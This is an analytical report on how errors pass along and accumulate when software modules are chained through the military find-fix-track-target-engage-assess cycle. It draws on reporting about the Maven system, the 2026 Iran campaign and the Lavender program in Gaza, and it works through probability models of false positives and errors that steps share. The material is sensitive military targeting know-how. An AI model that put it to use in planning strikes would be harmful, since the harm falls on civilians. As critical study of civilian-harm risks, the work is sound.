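# How errors accumulate when software is chained across the military targeting cycle

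## The targeting cycle and the software used in it

A targeting cycle is the repeated sequence by which a military finds, selects, attacks and assesses targets. For decades armed forces ran these cycles with maps, telephones and large staffs. Many now use software. One program marks vehicles in drone video, another joins the sightings into a path, and a third ranks the weapons within reach. A computer system or model that performs one such task is called a module, and the point at which one step's output becomes the next step's input is called a hand-over. Modules usually accept their input without checking it. If the first module labels a well-drilling truck as a missile launcher, the later ones will locate the truck, follow it and pick a weapon for it as if it were a missile launcher, unless a person or another program checks the label again.

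The US military divides the sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, or F2T2EA. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, lists what enters and leaves each of them. (A new edition replaced it in 2024.)

### Six steps and one truck

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a long truck under netting at the edge of a village. The truck could be a mobile missile launcher or a drilling rig, which looks much the same from above because it has a long chassis with a mast folded flat along the top.

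In the find step, a sensor picks up the truck and staff decide whether it deserves a closer look. Image-recognition software now does much of this first sorting. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, computer-vision models mark possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The output is a box and a label, often with a confidence score. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that classifiers sometimes report wrong labels with high confidence.

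Besides images, analysts use intercepted calls and captured documents, which translation software turns into searchable text. Link analysis software maps who is in contact with whom and marks the important people and places in the network. A translated call about "the long vehicle", from a phone linked to a missile unit, could be taken as evidence that the truck is a military target.

At the end of the find step, staff can confirm the truck as a target they had already planned for, send it on to the fix step, pass it to a slower planning process, keep watching it, or discard it. They can also enter it on the no-strike list, the register of things that forces may not attack. If staff send the truck forward, they submit it as a nomination, a proposal to approve a person, object or place as a target.

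Fixing means turning more sensors on the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. Fusion software correlates radar, imagery and intercepts. The step should yield a positive identification, coordinates accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay put. It should also rule out a drilling rig, if the new sensors supply evidence that the first picture lacked.

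Tracking software then joins detections from successive video frames or radar returns into one continuous path and keeps the identity from the fix step attached to it. If the truck drives under trees and a different truck comes out, the tracker may carry the label "launcher" over to the second vehicle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect staff who lose a track to repeat the fix step, and possibly the find step, but staff can do this only if someone notices the loss.

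In the fourth step, called "target", people decide whether and how to strike the truck. Staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to anyone nearby and choose a weapon. Weapon-effect models take in the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants and the conditions of delivery, and return the likely damage or the number of weapons needed. Other software matches the target to an aircraft or battery, and Maven's users can compare the candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel. Neither the weapon-effect models nor the matching software includes doubt about whether the truck is a launcher among its inputs.

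To engage a target, a commander sends the order to the chosen unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that once a human has approved the order, the Army's version of Maven passes it and the target data directly to the artillery's own control system. Doctrine calls for one more identification check before the attack and continued checking during it.

Assessment is the last step in the cycle, and its results inform further targeting. Software can help compare images from before and after a strike, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven can also process damage reports and generate new target lists within minutes. Under US doctrine, the first assessment covers only whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did, so a strike that destroys a drilling rig mistaken for a launcher would pass.

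These steps can happen quickly and in one place. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out the first five alone, finding and fixing a target almost at once, with a much shorter approval process.

### The longer cycle around them

F2T2EA is part of the fifth phase of the larger joint targeting cycle. The cycle's six phases are, in order, the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, analysis of the available capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment.

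In deliberate targeting, planners work through the earlier phases in advance for targets they already know about. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up too late for that, usually within the current 24 hours. The truck is a dynamic target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to both, but accept that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike.

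Planned targets also go through F2T2EA, but for them the steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions". Tracing an error may therefore mean checking decisions made before these steps began. If an analyst had listed the village yard as a launcher depot two years earlier, the mistake would predate the drone flight, and the people carrying out the find step would strongly expect to see a depot.

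The slower route doesn't guarantee error-free data either. Planning a day of air strikes takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs who build the target list in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If one headquarters moves a site to the no-strike list and another works from an old copy, the second may still attack the site. A single shared database would prevent this particular error, which is a good argument for connecting the software.

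### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Almost all the software in the truck's case is decision support, which analyses information or recommends options while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone switches it on. It does not have to contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase and decision support in several phases of the cycle.

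A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack, while one by a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun concede that this distinction can become unclear in practice, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without adequate checking. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much a person can still check once software has labelled a truck, given its position and recommended a weapon.

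### Maven and the Iran campaign

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers sort through drone footage. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. "Maven" now refers both to the wider programme, which includes image-recognition models, and to the Maven Smart System, the platform that combines those models' detections with other data. Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, projecting from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

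Language models came later, and Anthropic's Claude was the first. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude was one part of a larger platform, although some press coverage of the Iran war mistook it for the targeting system itself. The Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products, after a dispute over terms of use.

The more important change for the study of errors is in the hand-overs between systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. One system now does all of this work. This eliminates retyping mistakes, but it probably also removes some chances for a person to notice that a detection looked odd.

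The campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* also counts over 1,000 targets hit by the US on the first day, plus another 750 by Israel, and finds that the US pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after day 10. The White House, cited by Klare, counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the 13,000 figure for the one-month mark, but the White House's dating is more exact.

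It is hard to establish how much of this was due to Maven. The CSIS explainer on Maven calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system, but does not show how it arrived at the figure. CSIS's air-campaign analysts note that US forces were working through a long-standing Central Command target list that day, not finding 1,000 new targets in 24 hours. Such a list can contain old errors, as that day's strike on a school in Minab suggests. To explain the later pace, CSIS points to aircraft maintenance, tired crews and the time it takes to identify and validate new targets once the old list runs out. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Al-Monitor (2026) could only assume that it had played a central part. Cooper said that AI tools turn hours or even days of work into seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools.

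The best-known staffing figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, not from Iran. About 20 people there using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022 and attribute the analysis to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and their own institution, CSET; CSIS places it in a 2023–2024 exercise series. Either way, the figure compares an exercise with a war. It measures productivity and does not establish that the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000, or caught as many.

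A high strike count is likewise poor evidence of accuracy. The White House maintained that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented wrecked civilian buildings. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

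### Two ways for a chain to fail

A false positive is something wrongly identified as a valid target, like the drilling rig labelled "launcher". How common false positives are depends partly on the base rate, the share of valid targets among everything examined. If a drone films 1,000 long trucks and five are launchers, the base rate is 0.5 per cent, and even a good image-recognition model may flag more rigs than launchers.

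Cumulative failure is a harmful result of errors that pass through several steps or add up across them. For example, a label might be assigned with slightly too much confidence, a translation might be slightly wrong, and the coordinates might be off by the width of a yard. Staff might tolerate any one of these errors, but all three together could lead them to hit the wrong vehicle. Several steps may also fail together because they share a source, model or assumption, for instance when the find and fix steps rely on the same image model.

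Path dependence means that the result depends on the order of earlier outputs and choices, even when the total evidence is the same. An analyst who first reads an intercepted call about pump parts concludes that the truck is a rig and the netting is there for shade. If the analyst sees the label "launcher" first, they may think "pump" is a code word.

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between two kinds of failure. The chain can stop and miss a valid target because the model overlooks the launcher, the tracker loses it, or approval comes too late. The chain can also continue with a wrong target, leading to a strike that destroys the rig. This second kind of failure includes strikes on the right kind of object in the wrong place, and on a former barracks that is now a clinic.

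A successful strike on the launcher needs every step to work, so each added step makes a miss more likely. A mistaken strike on the rig has to pass every check, so an added step can help prevent it, but only if that step includes a new check of the truck's identity. A weapon-matching module that uses the existing label does not provide one. Staff may find a missed launcher again tomorrow, though it may fire tonight. A strike on a drilling crew is irreversible, and the campaign's statistics may count it as another target hit.

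A miss in one module can also lead to a wrong strike at the end of the chain. If a search of the no-strike list does not return a village clinic, or an image model fails to detect people standing beside a truck, the chain continues without information that could have stopped the strike. Testers therefore cannot assume that a module's misses lead only to missed targets and its false alarms only to wrong strikes. They need an end-to-end test, which runs the whole chain from first input to final result, to find out which failure follows.

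## Mapping what each step passes to the next

Testing the chain end to end requires a map of it, as does investigating a strike. Suppliers tend to draw their systems as boxes joined by arrows, with most of the detail inside the boxes. Tracing an error also requires detail about the arrows, meaning what each step passes to the next and how. For example, an image model and a tracker may both work well, while a tired sergeant retypes the label from one into the other and leaves out the time the picture was taken.

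### What to write down at each hand-over

A good way to start is to follow one past nomination and open the message, file or database entry at every hand-over. Manuals are less reliable because they list fields that staff may never fill in. Phone calls, slides and lists pasted between programs are also hand-overs and belong on the map.

For each hand-over, the mapper records:

- what the next step receives
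- what the previous step had but did not pass on, above all its confidence, the age and source of the information, and the alternatives it rejected
- who can change the information, or the settings that produced it
- whether a later correction reaches the people and programs that already hold a copy

For the truck under netting, the tracker might receive only a position and the label "launcher", without the image model's score, the time of the frame or the second-best label (drilling rig). A sensor operator can edit the label, but the artillery staff cannot. If the operator changes it, the tracker updates, but a nomination already sent to headquarters keeps the old label.

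Armed forces lose track of sources. Airwars asked the US military whether AI had caused the error in a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. In March 2026, Airwars reported that the military has no way of knowing whether a given strike involved AI. Without a record of AI use, an investigator cannot tell a model's mistake from an analyst's, and nobody can count how often the model is wrong.

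### Five ways for a hand-over to fail

Software often turns a probability into a yes or no before passing it on. Suppose the image model gives the truck a 62 per cent chance of being a launcher and a 31 per cent chance of being a rig, and the software marks everything above 60 per cent. The tracker then receives the word "launcher", just as it would for a truck at 99 per cent. This makes later evidence hard to use. At 62 to 31 the odds are two to one for a launcher, so a radar return that is three times as likely to come from a rig would shift them to three to two for the rig. If the tracker has only the word "launcher", the same return looks like noise. Someone eventually has to decide yes or no, because a commander must either strike or not, but that decision can wait until the evidence has been collected.

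If a database entry has no date, later users cannot tell whether it came from a survey in 2015 or one made this morning. The position of a moving truck is useless after a few minutes, while a building may serve as a barracks for ten years and then become a clinic within a week. An expiry date would require staff to recheck old entries. In a war, though, thousands of entries may expire at once, and staff who renew them without checking them will make old information appear current.

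Programs can also match a record to the wrong person or place. They join records by a phone number, a name or a grid reference, all of which look exact even when their link to the person or place is weak. A phone company's register might list a SIM card under the drilling foreman's name, although the foreman gave the phone to a nephew in spring. Every call the nephew makes now goes into the foreman's file. A confidence score won't reveal this, because the software is correctly scoring a file that mixes two people's activity. Requiring a second identifier helps if it doesn't come from the same register.

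Two steps may use the same term for different things. For example, the developers of an image model might define "military vehicle" as any vehicle an army owns, including ambulances, while the staff who receive its output take the term to mean a vehicle they may attack. Each team is applying its own definition correctly, and an accuracy test of the image model would count an ambulance labelled "military vehicle" as correct. The only remedy is to compare the written definitions on both sides of the hand-over, which is tedious and easy to skip.

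Finally, there may be no way for a correction to reach the people who need it. Suppose an analyst learns that the truck is a rig and changes the label. If the weapon-matching program and a planner's spreadsheet already hold copies of the record, those copies will still have the old label. It is also unclear whether a correction to the database entry for the school in Minab would have reached everyone using it. A system could keep a list of everyone who received a record and alert them when it changes. This works poorly across networks that are separate for security reasons, and frequent alerts about trivial edits would teach people to ignore them.

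### A fictional chain

In July 2026, Airwars published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, a US research group. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The story is fictional, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use all the technology in it. In the story, an army is watching a town in a neighbouring country, from which the opposing army has launched attacks. The watching army's software scans satellite images for unusual activity and has flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

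| Hand-over | What the next step receives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite software to surveillance staff | A "potential target" | How common such truck traffic is in the town |
| Phone tracking around the site to the analyst | An alert that a SIM card has entered the area | Who is carrying the phone, and how this visit differs from dozens of others each day |
| Intercepted text to machine translation to the analyst | The words "launching soon" | The dialect, other possible readings, and any check by a translator |
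| SIM card to phone register to personal profile | Christo, a man of 30 | Whether Christo still uses this phone |
| Profile to risk score to classification | "Member of the opposing army" | That Christo scored seven out of ten, the lowest score that counts |
| Three-minute review to command | A report that confirms Christo as a valid target | The evidence that the operator skipped |
| Drone image to strike recommendation | Three trucks, large boxes and four "military-aged males" | What is in the boxes, and whether Christo is there |

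The translation causes more harm than its row in the table shows. "Launching soon" triggers an emergency protocol, and because the threat now counts as imminent, the analyst has only three minutes to review the evidence. A possible mistranslation therefore leaves the analyst less time to catch it. The analyst can see the original text but doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

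Much of the evidence behind the score is weak. About 30 per cent of Christo's Facebook connections and 20 per cent of his Instagram followers belong to the opposing army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times. He has shared two posts that software classed as potentially endorsing its actions. In a town at war, a shopkeeper or a soldier's cousin could easily have a similar profile. To judge the score, the operator would need to know how many civilians in the town also reach seven, and nothing in the story suggests that the system provides this number.

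The drone image is the most misleading item in the chain because it looks like independent confirmation. The software that processes it recognises trucks and boxes, and classifies the people by their size and gait, but men loading chairs would look much the same as men loading rockets. The image also does not help to establish what the text meant or who sent it. The analyst still concludes that the boxes are probably linked to recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

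If the translator finds at this point that the text was harmless, someone would have to cancel the emergency, reopen the classification and withdraw the report from command. Airwars does not describe a way to do this.

The story is limited as evidence because its makers could decide what went wrong and when, so it cannot show how often any of these faults occurs. At least one similar case has happened in real life. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, described an Associated Press investigation of Israeli translation software in Democracy Now!'s broadcast interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. By Khlaaf's account, the software mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", and people were put on a target list as a result, though somebody caught the error.

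Khlaaf argues more broadly that military AI is a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws, which "build off of each other and feed into one another". People at the end of the chain accept the recommendation without looking for other evidence. The Christo story is a good example, because the translation affects the review and the review determines what command sees. But the argument does not establish that every chain makes errors worse. If the translator had been on duty, that extra step would have removed the error. Khlaaf also puts the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60 per cent, but names no study in the interview, and a single range for translation, face recognition and risk scoring can't be very informative.

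Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that the main failure lies in the incentives and institutions that make human oversight nominal. They accept that the technology is opaque and prone to overconfidence, but consider this often manageable through good design. Their argument is a good reason to record who can change a setting, and under what pressure, as well as what the software does.

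### The chain reported in Gaza

The most detailed public account of a real chain is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the software during the war in Gaza.

By their account, a program called Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and people with similar characteristics received high ratings. The army then chose a cut-off, and everyone above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

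A senior officer identified as B. told Abraham that this cut-off changed, and that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said the list sometimes included police officers and civil defence workers. The training data may have contributed to this. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. People whose phone habits resembled those of civil defence workers would therefore have received higher ratings.

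The best-known figure about Lavender, an error rate of about 10 per cent, comes from a random sample of several hundred names that intelligence staff checked roughly two weeks into the war. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind it. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, some 3,700 were on the list by mistake. That assumption is shaky, because a sample taken at one cut-off gives no error rate for a lower one. It is also unclear what counted as an error. Abraham first describes the sample as a check of affiliation with Hamas, and later treats the 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. A civilian clerk on the Hamas payroll would be correctly listed under the first definition but an error under the second.

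Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, an officer checked that the target was a man, typically by listening to the target's voice. This check could not detect a male civilian, however long it took. One officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each target. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that human approval at such speed reveals very little about who is being killed.

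Officers next copied names from the list into tracking programs, including Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when a person came home. One source added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to targets who had given their phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The tracking software could then work perfectly and still lead the army to the wrong family's house. The alerts also went out of date, and the army sometimes bombed a home after the target had left because nobody had verified the information in real time.

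Other software estimated how many civilians were in the house. Abraham reports that it took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood believed to have left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house of ten people counted as five, even if all ten had stayed. Officers compared the result with a fixed limit, which one source put at 15 civilians for a junior militant in the first weeks and another at 20. Fortune (2024) repeated the finding that such estimates were often wrong, but it was summarising the same investigation and could not verify its unnamed sources.

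*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. If there was none, an officer who discovered that a phone had changed hands could remove that target, but the next list might repeat the error.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes nearly all of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for every strike. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, sets out the same defence in more detail: the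 tools are a "very preliminary" step, and legal advisers and senior intelligence officers review the targets afterwards.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor presented *‘NAZA’* (2026), their documentary about Israeli targeting. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. The army called the film's picture of the process "distorted, misleading and disingenuous", as quoted in Kampmark's *The language of extermination* (2026). The film adds witnesses, but it comes partly from the reporter behind the 2024 account, so it isn't a fully independent check on that account.

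Both sides may be telling part of the truth, since the IDF describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. They disagree about one hand-over, from Lavender's list to the analyst. Access logs would show whether analysts opened the raw intelligence, and a count of rejected names would show whether the examination ever changed anything. As RUSI notes, outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems. The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others dated the approval for automatic use of the list to about two weeks into the war.

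Lavender would belong on the map even if it were called a database, because a database that links a man to somebody else's phone passes on an error just as a model does. Drawing on reporting about Gaza, legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that supposedly auxiliary systems now help identify, select and nominate targets.

### When a better module makes the chain worse

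Replacing a poor module with a better one may not improve the chain. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, explains why. Engineers often have a model for one problem and need one for a slightly different problem. Rather than start again, they train a small second model to adjust the first one's output, and later someone adds a third on top. The paper calls this a correction cascade. Each added model depends on the particular errors of those beneath it, so eventually improving any one of them can make the whole system worse.

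A fixed cut-off can turn an improvement in one model into errors later in the chain. Suppose an old image model typically scores launchers at 0.5 and rigs at 0.2, so the staff running the next module accept anything above 0.4. A new version scores launchers at 0.95 and rigs at 0.45. It separates the two better than the old one, but rigs now score above the cut-off, so the chain starts to nominate them. Analysts make similar adjustments in their heads. If they have learned that the model overrates trucks under netting, they will keep discounting its scores after an update has fixed the problem, and may dismiss a real launcher.

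The Google paper is more than a decade old and reports engineers' experience with commercial software, not measurements of military systems, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of model. The paper suggests either teaching the original model to handle the special cases itself or building a separate one. Both are easier inside one company than in a chain whose modules come from several suppliers. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude from military products, for example, could leave later steps tuned to a model that is no longer there.

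The map should therefore include the version of each module and any cut-off or correction that relies on that version. A military can also freeze all versions until it has retested the whole chain. This prevents surprises but keeps known errors in service for longer, which is hard to defend if an update would stop a model from overlooking people beside a truck.

### How much doubt to pass on

Much information is lost at hand-overs. Each step could pass on all scores, dates, sources and rejected labels, which between programs mostly requires storage and common formats. But the receiving program must also be able to use the information, and weapon-effect models have no input for doubt about a target's identity.

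Passing information to people is harder than passing it to software. The system in the Airwars story logs the evidence behind Christo's score, but the operator runs out of time and skips part of it, so adding more fields would not have helped. Precise scores can also do harm if they are wrong, because "97 per cent" sounds like a measurement.

Showing the user less also carries a risk, because whoever designs the screen decides which doubts the user sees. That choice can hide as much as a cut-off does. If a colour code turns green at 60 per cent, for example, the user can't tell a score of 60 from a much higher one.

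The most sensible compromise is probably to keep the full record in the data and show the user only what could change the decision. For the truck, that would be the strongest alternative (a drilling rig), the age of the picture, and whether anyone has checked the translation. A visible blank in one of these fields is easier to question than the single word "launcher", and the program could also refuse to forward a nomination until all three are filled in. Hurried staff may then type in anything that satisfies the form, so an auditor would need to compare a sample of entries with the original evidence.

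## Calculating the error of the whole chain

With a map of the chain, a tester can put a success rate on each step and calculate how often the whole chain works, usually by multiplying the rates. If two steps each work nine times in ten, both will work in 81 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9). A commander can use this figure to estimate how often the chain will hit a launcher, but the risk of hitting a drilling rig needs a different calculation.

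### The product rule

*Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer and colleagues, 2025) applies the product rule to F2T2EA. In its example, which uses invented rates, find, fix and track each succeed 90 per cent of the time, and target, engage and assess each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The whole chain then succeeds in about 37 per cent of attempts (0.9³ × 0.8³ = 0.373). The method is meant for real use. One author works at the Pentagon's operational testing office, which helped to fund the work, and the team has released MIMIK, software that draws such chains and simulates them thousands of times with random outcomes.

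A planner can use the formula to look for weak steps. Raising one of the 80 per cent steps to 90 would lift the whole chain from 37 to 42 per cent. Making one of the 90 per cent steps perfect would lift it only to 41.

Each rate in the formula is conditional, so the rate for tracking is the chance that tracking works once the fix step has worked. Multiplying conditional rates is always correct. Testers often have a rate for each module tested alone instead, and then they also need to know how far the failures overlap. If the six failure rates in the example came from separate tests, the chain might succeed anywhere between 10 and 80 per cent of the time. It would succeed 10 per cent of the time if the failures never coincided, because they would then add up to 90 per cent of attempts, and 80 per cent of the time if they all fell within the same 20 per cent of attempts. *PASC* (2026), a paper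 on language-processing software, likewise notes that certifying each stage separately does not certify that all of them succeed together.

Adams and colleagues offer three further versions of the model. The Markov version treats each step as a state and adds two end states, success and failure, which the chain cannot leave. With the same rates, it gives the same probability of success, 0.373. It could be more useful if it included loops, such as a return to the fix step after a lost track, but the published version has none. If every lost track led to a new attempt at fixing, with unchanged rates, the chain would succeed 41 per cent of the time.

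The beta-Bernoulli version replaces each single success rate with a beta distribution of possible rates, which better reflects the uncertainty when there are few test results. The example uses an average of 10/11, or 0.909, for every step (the paper prints 0.901), and the chain succeeds 56.4 per cent of the time. This is higher than 37 per cent only because the steps are assumed to be more reliable.

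The hierarchical version is the most flexible because each step can have a differently shaped range, and the settings behind the range can vary too. The user therefore has to simulate the result instead of solving a formula. The example gives 24.7 per cent, mostly because under its settings the tracking step succeeds only about 48 per cent of the time on average. None of these numbers shows that one version is more pessimistic than another.

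All four versions assume that every step either succeeds or fails, and that time has no effect beyond what the user has already built into each rate. Adams and colleagues call both assumptions strong and plan to relax them.

The effect of an early error could fade or grow over time. For AI modules in vehicles, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) assumes that an early error immediately makes later errors more likely, and that this effect fades exponentially as new sensor data arrive. A tracker with live video might recover this way, but a wrong label in a database might not, because no new data arrive to correct it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that AI agents on long tasks make more errors after an earlier error, and that the symptoms appear late. In both cases,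 it would be wrong to assume a fixed error rate per step.

### When the chain carries on with a wrong target

The more serious omission is that the model treats each step as either a success or a failure and assumes that a failure ends the chain. But a drilling rig mislabelled as a launcher continues through the chain, and every later step can count as a success. The 63 per cent failure rate in the first example is therefore not the rate of wrong strikes, and the 37 per cent success rate could include some wrong strikes if testers counted any confident label as a successful find.

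To calculate wrong strikes, a tester needs to know what share of valid targets each step passes on and what share of everything else it passes on.

Suppose a three-step chain screens 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets, and each step passes 90 per cent of valid targets and 5 per cent of the rest. The first step therefore passes 90 valid targets and 495 false positives. How many of these pass the later steps depends on whether the steps' errors are independent. If they are, a false positive from the first step is no more likely to pass the second than any other object that is not a valid target. The table compares this case with one in which steps two and three each pass 90 per cent of the first step's false positives.

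| | Valid targets left | False positives left, independent errors | False positives left, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step one | 90 | 495 | 495 |
| After step two | 81 | 25 | 446 |
| After step three | 73 | 1 | 401 |

Chaining filters out false positives when the steps' errors are independent, but not when they are shared. With independent errors, 98 per cent of the final nominations are valid. With shared errors, only 15 per cent are, the same share as after step one, because steps two and three each remove a tenth of the valid targets and a tenth of the false ones. Discarding a tenth of the nominations at random at each of these steps would have the same effect.

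Testing each module separately would not distinguish between the two chains. In both, step two on its own wrongly passes 495 of the 9,900 non-targets. The chains differ only in whether these are mostly the same 495 that step one wrongly passed.

A step's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it passes valid targets divided by the rate at which it passes other objects. Here it is 90/5, or 18. Each independent step that passes an object multiplies the odds that the object is valid by 18, so three steps raise those odds from 1:99 to about 59:1. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools that test computer security, shows that the more a second step repeats the first step's mistakes, the closer its ratio gets to 1, at which point it adds no information.

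Most real chains probably lie between the two columns. If steps two and three each passed a quarter of the first step's false positives that reached them, 31 would remain and 70 per cent of nominations would be valid. If each passed half, 124 would remain and 37 per cent of nominations would be valid.

Errors can overlap even if the modules have nothing in common, because some objects are harder to classify than others. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) gives an example with munitions that search an area and choose targets themselves. A non-target has a 10 per cent chance of fooling one munition on average, but this ranges from 5 to 20 per cent by type of object. Once one munition has been fooled, the chance that a second will be fooled by the same object is 14.5 per cent, because the object is probably one of the more deceptive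 ones.

The effect of that seemingly small change grows over several steps. Suppose 990 of the 9,900 non-targets are drilling rigs that pass each step 41 per cent of the time, and the other 8,910 pass only 1 per cent of the time. The average pass rate is still 5 per cent, but three steps now let through 68 false positives instead of 1, and nearly all of them are rigs.

Medicine has better public data than targeting does on how often two steps make the same mistakes. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (Kosack, Shanks and colleagues, 2017) compared eight rapid HIV tests on samples from six African sites. The test used as the first step gave 124 false positives among 1,474 negative samples. Another test, Vikia, was wrong on about 4 per cent of the negative samples overall, so if its errors were independent of the first test's, it would have repeated about 5 of the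 124. It repeated 46, while a third test, Stat-Pak, repeated 6. Either one would have removed most of the false positives as a second step, but Vikia would have left nearly eight times as many as Stat-Pak. These counts show the size of the effect, but the reasons why two steps share mistakes need a separate investigation.

Shared errors reduce the number of valid targets that the chain misses. If all three steps miss the same 10 of 100 valid targets, the chain keeps 90, compared with 73 if the errors were independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data on people who took the same bowel cancer test twice. The second test caught 8 of the 9 cancers that the first had caught. It also repeated 63 of the first test's 129 false positives, compared with an expected 11 if the errors were independent. A tester who counts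 only missed targets will therefore tend to prefer the chain with shared errors.

### The case for adding steps

The result in the independent column is excellent. Three mediocre steps that each wrongly pass about one non-target in twenty together pass about one in 8,000. Few single modules could match that rate, and a military that refused to chain software because errors might accumulate would give it up.

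Cazares (2017) makes the case with a hypothetical cargo scanner in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, an article in a US defence journal. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner catches 90 of them but raises 500 false alarms, so only 15 per cent of its alarms are real. A more expensive and more accurate scanner then examines those 590 items and confirms 108, of which 88 contain explosives. The share of real alarms rises to 81 per cent, while the share of explosives caught falls only from 90 to 88 per cent. The second scanner's task is also easier, because explosives make up 15 per cent of the items it examines, compared with 1 per cent for the first.

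Designers can miss even fewer targets by using many lenient steps. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) describes a face detector with 15 steps, each of which keeps at least 99.5 per cent of faces and lets through up to half of everything else. The whole detector keeps about 93 per cent of faces and passes roughly 3 non-faces in 100,000. Applied to the 10,000 objects, those rates would leave 93 valid targets and probably no false ones, which is better than the three strict steps on both counts. *Training Effective Node Classifiers for Cascade Classification* (2013) sets a similar design goal, with each step passing 99.7 per cent of targets and 50 per cent of everything else, but states that multiplying the rates assumes the steps make independent errors.

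A lenient chain also depends on running all its steps. After five of the fifteen, 309 false positives would remain. If staff under time pressure acted on the output of step five, they would be relying on results that the chain's designers never meant to be accurate at that stage.

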